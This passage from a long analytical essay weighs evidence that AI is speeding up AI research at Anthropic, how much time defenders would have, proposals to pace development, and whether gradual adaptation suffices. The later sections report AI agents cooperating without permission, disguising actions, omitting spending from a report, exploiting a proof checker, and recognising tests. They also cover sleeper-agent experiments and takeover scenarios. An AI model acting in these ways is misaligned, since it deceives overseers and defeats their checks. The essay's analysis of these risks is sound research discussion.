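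The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a more specific version of this objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, the best scores on Epoch's public index began to rise about twice as fast. OpenAI's models caused that change, and Anthropic's scores did not speed up similarly until late 2025. So each company has sped up once, by a similar factor, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Anthropic's acceleration might simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI got a year earlier.

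Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to help much. So a company's progress can double in speed without any self-improvement. The objection also fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. METR thinks AI has since become the main reason progress is still fast, but its grounds for thinking so were redacted, and the published scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it is right.

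Part of the acceleration may have been a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a sudden gain with Claude Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new and larger class than Anthropic's earlier models. If extra computing power explained the jump, later progress might slow again. METR's finding on training compute counts against that explanation, as does the continued fast improvement of later models. A jump followed by a 1.63-fold acceleration is less alarming than a steady doubling, but the data are too sparse to choose between them with much confidence.

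### Why does the public index look steadier?

Epoch AI's public index shows little sign of a new acceleration in 2026. In a September update, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The line METR fitted to Anthropic's recent scores rises by 29 points a year, according to dprkay. Dividing that by the 1.9-fold increase in pace gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, close to Epoch's figure, though the comparison is rough because the two indices use different tests.

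Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does find an earlier acceleration. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. The public record therefore shows fast progress that became faster once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

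A public and an internal series can differ because they cover different models. METR's figures include three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR attributes its own higher figure to the newer models it added, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

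A growing delay between training and release would hide an acceleration from the public, whereas a constant delay would only make it visible a few months late. Suppose a company's best internal model gains two points a month, and the delay before release grows from one month to four over a year. The internal score rises by 24 points that year, but the public sees only nine months of progress, or 18 points. Developers have had reasons to wait longer, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, so the public index may have become a worse guide to the laboratories' internal models.

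The public trend also follows whichever company is ahead. If Anthropic starts behind and then doubles its pace of improvement, the industry's best score may not rise any faster until Anthropic overtakes its rivals. Finally, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic works harder to improve on its internal benchmarks, which would push Anthropic's index above Epoch's independent one.

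### What do the companies' own figures measure?

In September, Anthropic published an automation index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends that line and calculates that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But leading a project under supervision is different from doing it alone, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

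The index is also a poor measure of speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's much larger estimate makes sense only if AI also speeds up the work that people still lead, as Anthropic's staff say it does.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as before AI tools. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

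In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR tries to work out what an eightfold increase in code would mean for researchers. He reasons that people would have written more than eight times as much code if AI had made it much faster to write and extra code were also very valuable, and less than eight times as much if neither were true. Code may therefore have become at least 23 times faster to write but of limited extra use, so that researchers now spend their time on other things. Or the speed-up may be smaller and the extra code more useful.

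Kwa concludes that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Productivity can rise much less than code output. For example, if coding accounts for a third of what a researcher needs to make progress, and code and other work can partly replace each other, eight times as much code only doubles productivity, because the gain is the cube root of eight. The gain is smaller if much of the extra code is unnecessary.

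The largest figures come from employees' impressions. In informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them without much thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

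OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

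This unevenness is central to Ramez Naam's criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Progress is often measured by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. From June to October, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks, which favour tasks with a clear right answer.

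Naam and METR could both be right. Anthropic might be improving twice as fast at tasks a computer can grade, but much less on real projects, because those are full of unclear goals and half-finished data. Naam and METR also study different companies. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI has. For an intelligence explosion, what matters most is how much of AI research resembles benchmark tasks, and a good deal of it does.

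### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that METR's result is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument is that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more:

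1. *From overall progress to software.* A model's abilities depend on training compute as well as on better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply the entire acceleration. Suppose each used to contribute half of all progress. To double the total, the contribution from software must rise from 0.5 to 1.5, which is a threefold increase. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must grow 2.5-fold. Cotra widens the range to between two and three, since the acceleration might be smaller and AI might explain only part of it.
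2. *From software to labour.* If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. *Keeping up the pace.* Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To maintain the new speed for months, AI has to help more and more, and Cotra guesses that by now it must be speeding up labour about tenfold.

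Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean something like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine new colleagues, who would have to coordinate and would get in each other's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

Her guess is close to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls, but METR considers that polling very weak evidence, so the match does little to confirm her guess. The calculation also depends heavily on its assumptions about the compute bottleneck. If labour and compute are good substitutes, the formula and starting weights used earlier imply that a two- to threefold gain in research takes only about three to six times the labour. If they are strong complements, even unlimited labour could at most double research.

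If software progress is going more than twice as fast because of AI labour, compute can't already be a severe bottleneck. But faster growth in the compute available for experiments could also explain the speedup. METR's published finding that compute was not the cause concerns training compute, so it doesn't rule this out.

### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

AI can speed up AI research without the feedback being strong enough for the acceleration to continue by itself. METR makes this distinction in its summary of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, Burtsev's reproduction number has to be at least 1.

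METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of how far the loop is from sustaining itself, though METR doesn't make it. If 38 percent of current progress exists only because of AI's help, then 100 units of progress from other sources, such as new chips, lead to about 38 more. Those lead to another 14, then 5, and so on, for a total of about 161. Because each round is smaller than the last, progress would fade if the other sources stopped. The loop would have to be about 2.6 times as strong to sustain itself.

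| Current pace compared with the old one | Share of current progress due to AI | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3 times | 18% | 5.4 times |
| 1.9 times | 38% | 2.6 times |
| 3 times | 53% | 1.9 times |

All three rows assume that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration. They also assume that the effects of AI's help have stabilised, which they probably haven't. The figures could be too low, because AI's contribution has been growing and the newest models have had little time to affect research. They could also be too high, because a sudden increase in research labour may produce a burst of easy discoveries that doesn't last.

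Naam has estimated that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. That is near the top row of the table, so much of his disagreement with the forecasters could be about whether AI has sped Anthropic up by a third or doubled its pace. Even his figure isn't very reassuring if the loop is getting stronger quickly, and in the Slack polls the reported productivity gain doubled within months.

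The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, however, emphasise that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. AI's help has to grow just to keep research moving at the same pace, and only growth beyond that makes research faster.

It is also unclear which part of the loop is the main bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tests a model with different sets of possible values for its unknowns. In about 80 percent of these sets, the more likely bottleneck was efficiency, the amount of research AI can do on each chip. If efficiency is the bottleneck, Anthropic's automation index could climb towards 100 percent without setting off an explosion, because AI would be able to do all the tasks but would need too much computation to do enough of them. In the remaining sets, a few tasks that only humans can do would matter more.

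METR found no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Progress can also continue without accelerating, so the absence of bottlenecks is not evidence that the loop has passed the threshold.

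### Anthropic's own alarm threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

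METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so small choices about the baseline determine whether the threshold has been met. Under the policy, the baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much. If the years before October 2025 were unusually slow, that rate would be higher, and so would the threshold. But Anthropic has to act on what it expects as well as what it has measured, and METR sees a significant risk of still faster progress.

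In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR separately assessed the models Anthropic had in mid-July. It agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration at the time, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If METR is right, outsiders learned of a possible warning sign nearly four months late, and only because Anthropic had invited an outside review.

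McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to its policy and how it will strengthen safety and security.

### Who changed their forecasts?

The AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano both moved their forecasts earlier after the study. Cotra calls the study the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, more important than the Hugging Face attack. She argues that a naive extrapolation, in which each acceleration makes the next one possible, leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz says progress is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, but he changed his own views only slightly because he had expected something like this.

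In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Its author took this to mean that AI was as useful as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour, whether in meetings or at the keyboard. He thought the claim very unlikely, but said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it. Cotra's tenfold estimate is for the same kind of speed-up, so anyone who shared his view and accepts her calculation has good reason to change their forecast. However, her calculation is much less certain than the doubling it starts from.

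Others barely changed their forecasts. Naam thinks forecasters should give more weight to data from real work, and on that evidence the gap between the forecasts and reality is growing. nostalgebraist doubts that Anthropic's acceleration has much to do with AI agents. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, did not shorten his forecast either, and distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. Wherever exactly one draws that line, the evidence from Anthropic so far is of weak recursion, because people choose the projects and make the most important contributions to training, and AI helps them work faster.

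There is a stronger case for moderately shortening the forecast than for leaving it unchanged. METR initially expected no large acceleration, had better access than any previous outside group, and came to believe there was one. But Cotra's one-year extrapolation also requires the acceleration to compound, and the published scores since October 2025 fit a straight line about as well as a curve that keeps getting steeper.

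If Anthropic has only caught up with OpenAI's earlier gains, its index should keep rising in 2027 by about 29 points a year, or more slowly as those gains run out. If the acceleration compounds, the yearly gain should climb well above 29 points, reaching 58 if it doubles again. Another year of scores, including those of unreleased models, would probably show which view is closer to the truth, but in Cotra's extrapolation superintelligence arrives before that year is over.

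## Could society's defences keep pace if AI progress accelerated?

Defenders can't wait for another year of Anthropic's scores before preparing. A dangerous new ability now takes roughly four to seven months to spread from the leading AI companies to anyone who can download a model. Some defences take less time, but many take much longer. Faster AI progress would change both how quickly abilities spread and how long defences take.

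### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

The buffer ends because copying an achievement is much cheaper than being first. Bernardi and colleagues cite the researchers Pilz, Heim and Brown, who observe that better algorithms and hardware have been lowering the cost of training a model to a given level for a decade. Toner adds that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She asks us to imagine that building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a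 few enrichment plants, but they would end up investigating anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent ban on a fixed level of AI capability would become similarly intrusive and still fail, so she would rather use the buffer to prepare.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a good marker for the end of the buffer. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that these models lag behind the best closed ones by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag for cyber tasks at four to seven months. Toner's figure of a couple of years is longer because a model can be free to download well before it is small enough to run on a gaming chip, but criminals can rent bigger machines.

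Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a typical lag of four to seven months would give attackers a comparable model between early August and early November. Four months is about twice as long as the NHS had to install the WannaCry patch before the attack, and many NHS organisations did not install it in time. By November, Anthropic's ledger recorded fixes for only a small share of the vulnerabilities it had found in open-source software.

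Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of open models with a dangerous capability. Researchers can also get better at predicting the capability, so that preparation starts before any model has it. Companies already run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. With enough warning, governments could train the operators of power grids, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Software companies could build the newest models' abilities into security products before attackers have the same abilities.

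But the buffer could disappear if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no warning from seeing that ability in a leading model first.

Faster progress could shorten or lengthen the time defenders have to prepare, depending on which developers speed up. Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so open models' four-month lag equals roughly 5 points. If every developer doubled its pace, open models would close that gap in two months. If only the leading company doubled its pace, its lead would grow to about 19 points after a year, and the others would need 16 months to reach the level it had then. Defenders would have longer to prepare for criminals, but they would depend heavily on one company for their best tools.

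Toner doesn't claim that any of this helps if AI systems themselves escape control. A misaligned model is already running inside its developer's network when the buffer begins. She is also pessimistic about what would happen if several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, alongside economic disruption and an international crisis. The same officials would have to deal with all of them.

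### How much does AI change during a repair?

A simple calculation, which is only illustrative, compares AI progress with the time a defence takes. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months. Over a repair that lasts *t* months, it grows by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

Chan and colleagues report that METR's measure of task length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Four months is therefore a moderately cautious choice for today's doubling time. The last column shows a much faster takeoff.

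| Defence | Time it takes | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CISA's deadline for the most urgent flaws | 3 days | 1.02 times | 1.07 times |
| A typical repair cycle, for illustration | 60 days | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| OpenAI's move to offline training | 128 days | 2 times | 18 times |
| Passing a law, for illustration | 2 years | 64 times | 17 million times |

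At today's pace, a 60-day repair has a fair chance of still working when it is finished, because AI won't be very different by then. A law is more likely to be outdated when it takes effect. Legislators might write it for systems that can do a day's work, but by the time it applies, AI could be doing tasks that take a person three months. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every month, it would quadruple in the time needed for even a 60-day repair.

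The factor of 17 million is a good reason not to extend the calculation far. If AI can now complete a task that takes a person one working day, two years of monthly doublings would bring it to a task that takes about 67,000 working years, and nobody has such a task to test it on. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have checked the growth models behind these debates only against growth of a few percent a year.

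An AI that can complete longer tasks also isn't a proportionally more dangerous attacker. A backup on a disconnected disk in a locked cupboard is as safe from next year's model as from this year's. Growth in AI capability matters more for defences that a cleverer system might get around, such as a monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour.

### Which defences can AI speed up?

The calculation so far leaves out the help defenders get from AI. Chan and colleagues think defences could keep pace with threats in largely digital areas such as cybersecurity, because AI can speed up both. AI can find a flaw, write a fix and test it without waiting for a factory or laboratory.

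Installing a fix is harder to speed up than preparing one. Suppose a 60-day repair cycle takes 20 days to find the flaw and prepare the patch, then 40 days to install it on people's machines. If AI made the first part instant, the cycle would still take 40 days. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every month, attackers' AI could handle tasks about two and a half times as long by the end of those 40 days.

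Some of those 40 days are a matter of choice. Phones install many updates overnight, and a hospital could let an AI agent patch its machines without waiting for a person to approve each patch. But the hospital would then have to trust the agent with its clinical systems, where a bad patch would spread just as quickly.

Defenders are at a bigger disadvantage in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer every dose of a vaccine. Chan and colleagues also point out that models that can help with biological weapons might arrive before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse.

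Politics is slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. AI could draft a bill in minutes, but legislators would still have to understand it, bargain over it and vote, and people may reasonably not want an AI to take over those steps.

Governments can avoid some of these delays by doing the slow work beforehand. Chan and colleagues want them to prepare measures, including emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict and loss of control over AI, and activate them as evidence arrives. They also recommend funding medical countermeasures now and giving citizens and civil society AI tools that can detect unlawful uses of AI. Many of Toner's proposals also rely on early preparation. Stockpiled protective equipment can help on the first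 day of an outbreak, however quickly somebody designed the virus.

### Would defenders have powerful AI too?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that a fast takeoff could transform even the slow, physical side of defence. He is replying to the AI 2027 scenario's pessimistic ending, in which a misaligned AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours.

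Buterin objects that the scenario gives this AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet the same scenario has cancer and ageing cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters, virus sensors and germ-killing lamps in people's buildings.

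He roughly estimates that, for airborne disease, cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, instant testing and quarantine threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied, these give an 18-fold reduction. He puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20 times and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

That is a little optimistic. The usual estimate is that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction in transmission would barely stop the spread at the top of that range, and a tenfold reduction wouldn't stop it even at the bottom. Multiplying the effects also assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them. But Buterin thinks an imperfect defence could still deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has something to lose, if an attack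 had a high chance of partly failing.

He is even more optimistic about software. If developers have AI that can find bugs or prove mathematically that a program does what it should, they can remove the serious flaws before release. Flaws would remain where people struggle to say exactly what a program should do, or where nobody cares much about security. He doesn't think either exception should apply to the systems that keep people alive. To protect people from manipulation, he would give them an AI that runs on their own device and works only for them. Politicians, civil servants and some company staff could get one first, since their decisions matter most in a short crisis.

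These defences work only if the leading AI does not control the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot hack everybody's defences at once, and does not dominate the flow of information so completely that people no longer want to defend themselves.

This plan could easily fail because AI companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else gets them. If progress became ten times faster, a defender four months behind would be missing more than three years of progress at today's pace. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants AI to be widely distributed and opposes helping one well-meaning company win the race. His reply is therefore much stronger if many developers go through a fast takeoff together than if one pulls far ahead.

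Attackers can also choose where to strike. An AI planning to release a pathogen could pick a city with few sensors, and an AI that failed to hack one power station could try a thousand others. Layers of protection would slow the damage, but the second-strongest AI would have to protect a great many places from the strongest, which might need only a few weak ones.

Defenders also have to trust the AI that protects them. *If Anyone Builds It*, the companion website to a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that an AI clever enough to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous itself. If developers train both systems with similar methods, the defender's AI could also have similar flaws.

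This problem is less serious when defenders can check the work without trusting whoever did it. A simple program can check a proof that some software is secure, even if a misaligned AI wrote the proof. But the checker has to be sound, and in one experiment AI agents exploited a bug in a proof checker. An AI's advice on responding to a political crisis would be much harder to check.

Another objection on the website is that any list of defences may be incomplete. A superintelligence that couldn't order dangerous DNA might found a religion, or buy robots and build a secret laboratory. This objection has no very convincing answer for an AI vastly more intelligent than people. But against a system only somewhat more capable than today's, closing the obvious routes could make an attack slower and easier to notice.

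Buterin wants AI to advance more slowly. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty. He also thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware would probably be the least intrusive way to slow AI progress. The technology that makes hardware secure could also help inspectors verify compliance with the treaty.

### How could society buy time?

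In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about this problem, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further and calls for companies to slow the improvement of their models, though he doesn't want to halt training altogether. He cites the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its successors. In passages quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that even an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks researchers can still learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong.

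Staged access, which Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, is the mildest available measure. It makes better use of the buffer, but the extra weeks are wasted if maintainers can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. It also does little about a dangerous model inside the company. Elon Musk's version of pacing has the same weakness. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from public use. An intelligence explosion could happen entirely within the companies, giving outsiders even less warning.

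Agreed thresholds can apply to development inside AI companies as well as to release. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could make both continued development and release depend on adequate safety measures. Anthropic's own policy already requires extra safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of capability. Thresholds let people decide what to do in advance, under less pressure, so a company can respond on the day it crosses one. But people have to agree on where to set them, and METR's estimate for Anthropic showed how much can depend on the choice of baseline. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has yet found a precise way to define the start of an intelligence explosion.

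Auditors embedded in AI companies could make thresholds harder to evade. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to hosting them, and OpenAI has promised to follow. Amodei wants the auditors to have access much like an employee's, so that they can examine how a company trains its models and whether it follows its own safety rules. Chan and colleagues compare this to the supervision of nuclear plants and banks. The auditors could notice problems months earlier than outsiders do now, though they wouldn't slow AI down by themselves. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show why they also need the right to publish what they find.

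The most direct measure is a limit on how fast capabilities may rise, which a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues calls a "speed limit". If task length were allowed to double at most once every four months, it could grow only 1.4-fold during a 60-day repair, however many AI researchers a company had. To enforce the limit, inspectors would need a test of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate and a way to see what large data centres were doing. Chan and colleagues propose developing ways to pause particular research jobs in those data centres, and running some automated research on networks with no outside connection.

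A limit that applies only to the leading companies can shorten the adaptation buffer. Suppose a leading model would normally gain a dangerous capability in month 6 and open models would gain it in month 10. If the leaders slow down and reach it in month 9, while open developers keep their pace, defenders have one month to study the capability instead of four. The slowdown might still be worthwhile, because it delays when a leading model could escape control. Open developers would probably slow down somewhat too, since they learn from the leaders. But defenders against misuse would gain much more from a limit that covered everybody.

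This is also the hardest kind of limit to agree on. Amodei would start with companies in democratic countries and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Meanwhile, he wants to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States. Alberto describes the initial reaction in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

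Even a limit that everybody obeyed would have serious drawbacks. Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI and medicine, a delay could lead to many deaths. Governments could also abuse their new powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

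The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar argument from nuclear history. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those limits were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium. Training the most advanced AI requires huge clusters of chips, which create a comparable bottleneck, but it weakens as the same capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. Limiting the pace of the leading models is therefore more realistic than permanently banning a particular capability.

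In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that in practice safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful management will be enough for superintelligence. He also objects that Anthropic's own racing encourages others to race.

People also disagree about when to slow down. A slowdown now would delay useful products, and researchers could only study models less capable than the ones they fear. If companies wait until the danger is closer, they may learn more from each month of delay, but they will need the means to stop. Paul Christiano (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow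 down later, when it matters most. This is a good reason to at least start building the inspection tools and negotiating the rules now. If an agreement takes two years to reach and the takeoff lasts one, governments would have to start negotiating before they could be sure a takeoff was coming.

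## Would adaptation be enough if AI progress stayed gradual?

If AI kept improving at roughly its present pace, governments and companies would have much more time to fix problems than in a fast takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that society could then leave most of the work on AI risk until later. In 2017 he wrote that the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk was still "foom", a fast, local takeoff in which a small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. In his view, someone who thinks this unlikely should see much less value in early safety work.

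Hanson made an exception for people who want the present generation to keep tight control over all future ones, human or artificial. He thinks such control is very hard to achieve and isn't sure it is worth pursuing.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson compares AI systems to organisations. Firms and nations are far more powerful than any individual, and in some ways more intelligent, yet people mostly keep them under control. They do this by taking an organisation to court, buying from a competitor, shunning it or voting against it, and rarely by approving each decision or studying its motives. Hanson expects the usual methods to work on AI too, unless a local takeoff makes one system stronger than all the institutions that could restrain it.

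Owners also have their own reasons to keep control. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson gives the example of an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He accepts that an AI running a whole firm or an army would be a harder case, because it could do a lot of damage even if its investors or government cut off some of its supplies.

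Hanson also argues that early work is inefficient. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They would know too little about either to do anything useful, and their descendants would have more resources. He worries too that if people warn the public too early, it will have stopped listening by the time the danger is real.

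Part of this case is now out of date. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he wanted researchers to wait for concrete systems before trying to fix them. Those systems now exist, and some have broken into Hugging Face. By his own standard, researchers now have good reason to work on the failures these systems have shown. His more lasting claim is that ordinary methods of control will be enough as long as no single system suddenly pulls far ahead. But even without a takeoff, a failure could be permanent, stay hidden, resist repair or never look like a failure, and any of these would violate at least one of the five conditions for adaptation.

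### What if one failure is enough?

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, accept the comparison with cybersecurity for AI that does one narrow job. When such a system fails, people lose money or privacy, or occasionally their lives, and the developers get another chance. They might not get one if a superintelligent system fails. Cybersecurity therefore tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to prevent them all.

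They say this standard cannot be met, because every security system eventually fails. They don't think a ban on general AI would work either, since the hardware keeps getting cheaper. They suggest people could get most of the benefits from narrow systems, such as a chess program that cannot learn to sort mail.

Even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one if it never falls. If the chance of an irrecoverable failure is 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is only about 37 percent. But if people learn from smaller failures and halve the yearly risk every ten years, the chance of never having an irrecoverable failure is about 82 percent. An 18 percent chance of catastrophe is still terrible, but the calculation shows that safety doesn't have to be perfect from the start. The risk has to fall quickly enough, which requires developers to learn something about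 fatal failures from the survivable ones.

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that many of the problems that matter for superintelligence don't appear in systems too weak to do great harm, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try". Slow progress doesn't remove this difficulty, because some AI system will still be the first that could take over if it tried.

The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against MIRI's view. Agents cooperated without permission and disguised what they were doing while they were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, so developers can study at least some of these problems early. But those agents were trying to pass a test. A system that could realistically expect to seize power might behave in ways that nobody has had a chance to observe.

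Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also go too far when they treat success as all or nothing. They themselves say that nobody has made human beings safe, and that the best anyone can hope for is to keep people's bad behaviour at a level society can survive. Society survives dishonest people partly because hardly any of them can overpower everyone else. It could survive faulty AI systems for the same reason if many systems had similar abilities and different faults. This protection would be much weaker if most systems were copies of one model, because they would share its faults and might work together.

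### What if an AI system hides its faults?

The taxi firm in Hanson's example can see that its passengers are still waiting. It would find it much harder to notice an AI that scheduled every car correctly while secretly copying the firm's data, and it wouldn't start a repair if the system seemed to work.

MIRI cites two early experiments on this kind of concealment. In "Sleeper Agents", published in January 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model hid these instructions during tests and reasoned, rather incompetently, about when to lie so that its testers would release it. Later that year, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported similar findings about OpenAI's o1-preview.

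The agents of 2026 had some of the abilities an AI would need to pretend to be safe so that people would release it. In the Trajectory Labs experiment, some agents recognised the copy of Epoch AI's website and went back to the real one. An OpenAI model spent a stranger's test cryptocurrency and didn't mention the spending in its report. Neither case shows an AI pretending to be safe to get released, but an agent that can tell a copy from the real thing could also behave differently in a test.

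This makes test results hard to interpret. A model might misbehave in 10 percent of real tasks but recognise nine out of ten tests and behave well in those. Testers would then see it misbehave in only 1 percent of tests. If the developer retrained the model until it passed every test, that result could mean either that the fault was gone or that the model had learned to recognise all the tests.

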